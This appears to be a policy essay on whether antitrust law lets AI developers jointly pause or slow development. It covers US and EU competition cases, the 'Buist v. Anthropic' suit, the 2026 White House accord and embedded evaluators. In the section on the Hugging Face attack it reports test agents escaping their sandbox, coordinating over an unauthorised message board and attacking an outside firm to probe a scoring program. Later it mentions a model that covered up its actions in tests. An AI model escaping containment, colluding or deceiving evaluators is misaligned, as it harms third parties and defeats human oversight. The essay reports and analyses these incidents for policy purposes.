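Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so the courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal "per se", meaning they will not consider any justification. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

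Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The defendants may answer that it makes their products better or cheaper, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the judge's choice of test matters a great deal.

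A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because rivals agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this puts it at risk of the outright ban. He quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling against the NCAA, which runs American college sport and had limited how many football games were televised. The Court said judges ordinarily condemn output limits without further inquiry. However, it examined the NCAA's limit before striking it down, because teams cannot play in a league without some common rules. AI developers would find that argument harder to use, since each can build a model without the others.

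A company that violates US antitrust law can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their loss and collect the whole amount from any one of the conspirators. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of what the firms are doing.

### The engineers who pleaded public safety

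Firms have tried to defend limits on competition by arguing that they protect safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that judges could not make an exception because competition seemed dangerous in one profession.

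The ruling is narrower than it sounds. The society had banned discussion of price on every job, simple or complicated, which mostly protected its members' fees. It had not set a standard for a safe bridge. An agreement to run a particular test before releasing a product is quite different. But the usual argument for a pause is that competition makes developers careless, and the engineers made the same argument for their ban. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be bystanders who had bought nothing from them, although bridge collapses kill bystanders too.

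Judges have some reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down, because such a pact can save every member money and outsiders may have trouble telling whether its purpose is safety or profit. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced exhaust fumes. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install new equipment before the others. They settled that year without admitting anything.

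The opposite worry is that the law blocks the agreements that would work best. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect anyone to pause. If they sign a formal pact, they risk falling under the outright ban. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still halt another firm's work.

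A binding commitment is believable if it includes a duty to notify the other firms, a means of checking compliance and a penalty for cheating. The worst legal difficulty is that a plaintiff would use those same clauses to prove that the firms had conspired.

### Ways to cooperate within the law

Sharing safety information is the least risky form of cooperation under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint tests, reports of near-misses, the exchange of safety methods and pooled computing power among the forms it could take. Courts would normally weigh these case by case, and the benefits are easy to explain. Firms still have to avoid discussing prices and launch dates. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, in an act set to expire after ten years.

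Firms now have less official guidance on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued joint guidelines in 2000 that recognised the benefits of such cooperation, but withdrew them in 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work.

Industries may also write common safety standards if they do not rig them. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires, feared that an American fire safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel conduit makers in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). A standard is legally safer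 when experts choose it on technical evidence, outsiders have a say and any firm that meets it can sell its products.

Firms that want reassurance can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which will state in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, for example, it told the electricity industry's research institute that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information on computer security. Such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, the states or the courts, and the department can change its mind.

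The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives stronger protection. If the president or a delegate finds a possible direct threat to national defence, the government can invite competitors to form a "voluntary agreement". The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials take part in the meetings, the participants keep records, and the agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. Firms that keep to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let rival suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical goods.

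That precedent was about increasing supply. A lawyer could argue that slowing a dangerous technology also serves national defence, but the developers could not start the process themselves and would need a president who agreed. The act also only permits firms to cooperate, without obliging them to join or to stay.

### The European exemption

The European Union's treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions needed to achieve these benefits, and leaves substantial competition in place. Since 2004 firms have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. A separate regulation exempts much joint research in advance, but rivals can rely on it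 only if their combined market share is 25% or less.

In 1999 the European Commission exempted from competition law an agreement under which nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models. Buyers would have fewer cheap machines to choose from, but the Commission estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost. The decision is the best precedent for a safety agreement that takes products off the market, because the Commission counted benefits to people who were not buying a machine.

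In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tank of cleaning fluid. AI developers that agreed to slow down would have to prove that their agreement promoted technical progress, which would be difficult because the agreement would slow technical development.

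### Self-regulation under supervision

The American securities industry has had a more complete answer since the 1930s in the self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Thomas (2026) argues for copying this model in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, and describes how it works at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to FINRA, because a firm that deals in securities with the public must join. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

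FINRA writes rules on conduct, record-keeping and supervision, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can change or reject them. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment and often take a few months. FINRA inspects its members, fines them and can expel them permanently. A member may appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. INPO can also inspect reactors, but it cannot fine their operators.

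SEC supervision also protects such a body from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision, so the exchange had no immunity. Twelve years later the Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions because the SEC supervised them. Price-fixing is normally the clearest antitrust offence, so the second ruling shows how strong the protection is and how much it can cost customers.

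Supervision also failed to stop dealers from putting their own profits first. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC later made the dealers' association put more outsiders on its board. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of its kind.

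Thomas proposes that Congress create an agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading AI developers already belong, and require every large developer to join. The forum would have about a dozen members, making it easier to supervise than FINRA. Thomas also plays down the danger that members would write rules to keep out newcomers, on the grounds that building a leading model already costs billions of dollars. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a dozen rich companies could dominate a small agency, and a newcomer with a cheaper method is the competitor they would most like to burden.

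### The suit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and asks for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

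The plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the leading developers to slow down together, and senior figures at the other three had endorsed the call the same day. The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies had met regularly in a working group since July.

Prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a different kind of loss. They argue that subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly. If ten million subscribers paid $20 a month and a court decided that a slowdown had removed a tenth of the value, a year's loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million after damages were tripled. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement is too recent to have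 affected any product yet.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules or an exemption. They oppose collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut" in a remark quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements, which suggests that he fears AI itself as well as collusion.

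The companies will probably first argue that they never agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint because the telephone companies' similar behaviour could just as well have come from separate decisions. Elon Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right", but did not commit to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI did make a promise, but it was to admit independent evaluators. The working group could be more damaging, depending on what its members discussed.

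The firms can also argue that the law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, that a judge should weigh a safety measure rather than condemn it outright, and that subscribers have lost nothing so far. These arguments may help the firms in court but harm them elsewhere. The easiest way to defeat the suit is to show that the public statements bound nobody, but this would also show people who had hoped for a real slowdown that they could not rely on those statements.

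Lawyers and the developers themselves disagree about whether the developers need an exemption from competition law to work together on safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also think companies can work together on safety without an exemption.

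The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees about joint tests and warnings of threats, but according to the same column, it considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation. Much of the disagreement disappears once these two kinds of agreement are considered separately. The remaining disagreement is over how far the risk of a suit alone deters firms. Felstead believes it deters them even from agreements they could successfully defend in court, because a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation and triple damages. The September suit makes that more plausible, since it was filed within a week of the statements it challenges.

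SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported in late October that the plaintiffs were opposing both moves. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Levine gives 23 December 2026 as the date of the first case conference. The suit is still a proposed class action, and the court has not decided whether a slowdown pact existed or would be illegal.

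Both fears about competition law are reasonable. A common test that any developer can pass leaves room for competition, and the law mostly permits such tests. A common speed limit protects whoever is ahead, so it is sensible to want a public body to set or supervise it. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop at a certain point, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. American CFC makers were in that position when the government gave them quotas. Without such a law, the ban on agreements makes it harder for firms than for states to commit themselves.

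### Takeovers, bankruptcies and newcomers

Seven oil companies founded TOVALOP in 1969, and by 2001 mergers had reduced them to four. States seldom disappear, and when the Soviet Union did, Russia took over its place in the test ban. A firm's promises may not bind its buyer. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide in 2001 and has always denied that it inherited any responsibility for Bhopal. A buyer that acquires a firm's factories or software but not the firm itself can often avoid taking on its contracts, unless those contracts forbid a sale to any buyer who will not accept them.

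Bankruptcy is a worse problem, because American law lets a bankrupt company abandon many of the contracts it has not finished performing. The other parties can claim damages, but they must do so alongside the other creditors and may recover very little. A financially weak firm's commitment is therefore only as reliable as its insurer or guarantor, which is why TOVALOP required shipowners to carry insurance.

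Newcomers are a more common danger. Suppose the five firms in the earlier example each sell a million units a year, so the $2 million safeguard adds $2 to the cost of each unit. A sixth firm that hasn't signed the agreement could skip the safeguard, charge $1 less and still earn $1 more on every unit. The members would lose customers to it and remain exposed to its accidents. New nuclear powers have also appeared since 1963, but becoming one took many years and a large part of a government's effort.

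An agreement can survive the arrival of new firms if those firms need something that its members or their allies control. For example, nobody can open a reactor in the United States without a licence, and tanker owners wanted cargoes from the oil companies. But commitment is harder when it is easy to start a firm and newcomers can raise money and find customers without the members' help.

### Shareholders and insurers, voters and generals

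A chief executive can sign a safety contract within days, usually without a shareholder vote. Treaties take longer because parliaments can reject them, as France's did with the European Defence Community, and generals can demand conditions, as the American Joint Chiefs did over the test ban.

Firms can leave a safety agreement quickly for the same reason that they can join one quickly. Shareholders may tire of a costly promise when a rival pulls ahead, and they can replace the directors. Shareholders sometimes press for safety, but usually only after the harm has happened. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, a Delaware court let shareholders sue the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

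Insurers can demand precautions before an accident, as the reactor owners' insurer did, but only for losses small enough to insure. Thomas reports that private insurers together offer a nuclear plant $500 million of liability cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion for one commercial aircraft. Voters have more to fear from the largest disasters than shareholders do, and voters' alarm over fallout helped to start the test ban talks. On balance, firms are easier to sign up to an agreement than states, but harder to hold to it without an outside body that will punish violations.

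### Auditors and spies

A contract can give an auditor the right to read a firm's records, and a court can order the firm to hand them over if it refuses. But a government that admits inspectors can later shut them out. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Both governments could still watch each other with satellites and other intelligence, whereas a company that stole a rival's secrets would be committing a crime.

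Checking firms is therefore easier than checking states if the firms have agreed to it, and harder if they have not. An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor looks for, as the chemical industry discovered when compulsory certificates made no measurable difference to emissions. Audits can also raise problems under competition law, because rivals that see each other's research plans in an auditor's report may gain the information they need to collude. The auditor can reduce that risk by telling a firm's rivals only whether it passed.

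### Firms and states compared

| Difference | Firms | States | Is commitment easier for firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can enforce contracts and fine firms | Need a state's consent and cannot compel it to obey | Easier, if the contract is lawful |
| Freedom to agree | Competition law forbids many limits on output or innovation | Free to restrict themselves | Harder, unless government requires or supervises the agreement |
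| Survival | Mergers and bankruptcies can end a promise | Rarely vanish, and successors usually inherit treaties | Harder, unless an insurer or buyer takes on the promise |
| Newcomers | Can appear quickly and undercut members | Appear rarely and slowly | Harder, unless newcomers need a licence, cover or customers from those inside |
| Who they answer to | Shareholders and insurers | Voters and generals | Easier to sign, harder to keep |
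| Checking | Audits, with courts behind them | Intelligence and inspection treaties | Easier, once firms have agreed to audits |

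## AI developers: pledges since 2023 and the incidents of 2026

The leading AI developers have promised since 2023 to build their products safely, but they have given no outside body the power to enforce those promises. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 alarmed the whole industry. Over the next five months, developers called for slower development, signed a joint statement at the White House and asked Congress for a law, but by December they still had almost no obligations to one another.

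### Promises made before the incident

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated. Their promises included testing models before release, guarding them against theft and sharing information about risks. Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without naming an auditor or anyone who would hold the companies accountable. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024.

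In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies using what each had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 scored zero. Some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct, though outsiders had no other way to check.

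Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger (*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, 2026) that the White House knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office.

In September 2023 Anthropic made its own, more demanding promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries made a similar promise, with each to set its own risk limits. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone loses ground to those that continue, so the promise was bound to be hardest to keep in a close race. Anthropic faced no penalty for dropping it,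 because no one else had a say in the decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well groups of AI agents could perform computer security tasks. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without asking a person at each step. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on unreleased models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

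METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. The test's designers had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

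Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This timeline is a guess by the head of a rival company, but his argument depends less on it than on the finding that hundreds of agents worked together on something nobody had asked them to do.

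He also asked every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026), Google and Meta disclosed incidents too, and a United Nations panel said existing safeguards were "unraveling". The nuclear utilities had reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island, when each saw that another's mistake could ruin it.

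Others were much less worried. Trump called reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX" that his opponents were exploiting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, considered the fears a "distraction" and said developers should answer for any damage their agents did. Tinsley and colleagues found a similar split in their experiments on near-misses. Government action was less likely because the president was among the less worried.

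### Calls for a slower race

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July and signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several of Anthropic's founders. They wanted the option of slowing down later, rather than an immediate slowdown, because no company or country could safely slow down alone.

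The letter appeared twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack but does not mention it. It is about the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that in June, before the attack, Anthropic had called on the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause. The attack therefore added urgency to an existing proposal, much as the missile crisis did for the hotline of 1963.

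In mid-September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He wrote that he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak for studying them to reveal much about their dangers. He argued that an extra year or two would now let researchers find and correct faults in systems that can deceive and attack.

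His plan had three steps. Developers would first admit outside evaluators. Those in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian ones they could verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

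Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk endorsed it but promised nothing. Subscribers then sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. These checks could make a later agreement on speed possible, because each company would have some reason to believe the others were keeping to it.

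In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors work only because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less will want to work there, and if Anthropic's backers match that salary, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts.

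INPO's history suggests that closeness to the industry is the smaller of these problems. Many of its inspectors were on loan from other operators, yet they gave Peach Bottom the lowest possible grade. A reactor owner that turned inspectors away risked losing its insurance, whereas an AI developer that dismisses its evaluators loses only some public trust.

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises both companies for admitting evaluators but finds that neither has given them the full access of an employee. The companies have trade secrets, which are expensive and awkward to protect while outsiders look around. Mowshowitz supports embedding evaluators, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than Karpf's.

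### The White House accord

Before the accord, the administration preferred informal arrangements. In early August it reviewed a voluntary framework for testing models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the country could not rely on "secret, voluntary rules".

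On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with him. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD were at the White House that day but did not sign.

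The accord describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from breaking into other systems. An internal team confirms that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" these layers. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the American government. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He found the word "will" only in the accord's one mutual promise, that the companies "will meet regularly" to set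 standards.

In the final sentence, the signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this", which is firmer than Martin allows. But the accord sets no deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. However, the passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* call only for a partnership with an auditor or evaluator, which need not place anyone inside the company.

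When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation a "recipe for disaster". Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall's objection that companies could define safety for themselves, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's complaint that the accord leaves out any slowdown. Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days before he signed the accord.

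The accord might gain some force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could punish a signatory for breaking its pledge. A company that never hired an auditor would be the clearest target. Even then, the commission usually responds to a first deception by ordering the company to stop, and fines follow only if the company disobeys. The FTC did open an investigation of several AI companies, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its subject as unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and does not mention breaches of the accord.

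### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, after President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. But Sanger reported that the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from both countries to start talking about safety. Even if the channel works as well as the 1963 hotline did, it will not limit what either country builds.

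Progress before that had been slow. The Biden administration spent about 18 months persuading China to join it in a one-sentence statement that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chinese state media described Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition. They said a safety framework without China would not be global, though they too saw a risk that people could lose control of AI. Britain's prime minister has called for a global pact, which would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined.

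### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic went public in November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wanted Congress to pass. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, or longer if a qualified agency extended the wait.

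He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a developer finished a new model every 90 days with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would keep each model from helping until work began on its second successor. If AI cut the cycle to 45 days, the same wait would delay that help until the third successor. The rule would therefore become stricter as development sped up, whereas a fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve.

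Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, still thinks the wait is too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Researchers could, after all, keep using older models while they waited.

OpenAI's leader separately called for tighter rules on the same day. Grande (2026) reports that both men pointed to their companies' recent decisions to hold back models that had not met their safety standards. OpenAI had already asked for compulsory national regulation in September, and late that month it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had been covering up its actions in tests.

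Anthropic had also acted on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also barred the use of each new model that advances the frontier in research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

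The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants for the whole industry. This may be because a company risks less by waiting when its rivals must wait too. If so, the difference roughly indicates how much competition reduces safety, although a trial run might also start with a short wait for practical reasons.

Rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is scornful of Amodei, lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had not held back for long either. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, and that both it and OpenAI say they aim to moderate the pace rather than stop.

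### What was binding in December 2026

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until federal rules existed. In October, the industry drafted its own bill, which would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Congress had passed neither. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters of either would have to start again in January 2027, when Democrats take control.

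Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's own promises binding, but the company may change them if it publishes the change and its reasons. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one framework for the California law and keeps another as its real policy. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or other serious harm, so a company may not have to report a near-miss. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

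The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Martin puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion, 3% of which is $138 million. A fine of that size could change a company's plans, whereas a $1 million fine is trivial beside the $8 billion operating loss Anthropic reported that year.

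The American government also has power that it rarely uses. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security. The government did not need developers' consent to impose these controls, and no developer had agreed to them in advance.

| Arrangement | Who has accepted it or must obey | What it is | Cost of breaking it |
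|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed training and releases | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | One-sided act | None; the company decides when to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | One-sided promise | Loss of public trust |
| White House accord | Six companies | Joint pledge; the only mutual promise is to meet | No set penalty; possible FTC action for deception |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Agreement to communicate | None |
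| California's AI law | Large developers | Law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models sold in Europe | Law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Export controls | Any developer the American government chooses | Government order | Fines or prosecution |

Every obligation in the table that a company could not abandon at will came from a government. Most of these obligations predated the incident or were unrelated to it.

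### Self-policing, law, a ban or a treaty

Supporters of self-policing argue that fixed rules would soon be outdated. Cato adds that companies can hire expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and that after an accident the auditors' reports would help a court tell recklessness from bad luck. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, considers the accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. He may well be right about the wait, but the companies' own monitoring had failed all summer, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that compulsory audits can leave conduct unchanged when each company sets its own goals.

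In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has also warned that companies might use safety to build a "moat" around themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that developers who can afford many lawyers will write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

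Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is the industry's October draft, which contained none of the strong measures in the essay. He expects the company to keep opposing strict laws, but would be glad to be proved wrong. Both accusations could be true, since a company can favour rules it already follows and resist those that would stop it from selling a model. Amodei now says that states should be free to pass stronger laws than Congress and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, but Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

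Those who want a ban think regulators cannot make case-by-case decisions safely. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to measure what a model might do in future, so official approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would accept a halt that included everyone, which would address his concern about authoritarian states such as China but not his concern about lost benefits.

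Thomas's proposal for a supervised industry body, and others modelled on INPO, fall between self-policing and a ban. The signatories of the accord have already agreed to meet and set standards, and their companies share a reputation, as the reactor owners did. The companies have no common insurer that could require them to join such a body. The government can take a product off the market, as it did in June, but it has not used that power to make them accept one another's inspections.

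Advocates of a treaty disagree about how to bring China in. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and brakes that each could enforce without trusting the other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have frozen an American lead, and a threat would not have removed that objection. An offer that let China catch up might remove the same objection from China, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls that hold China back.
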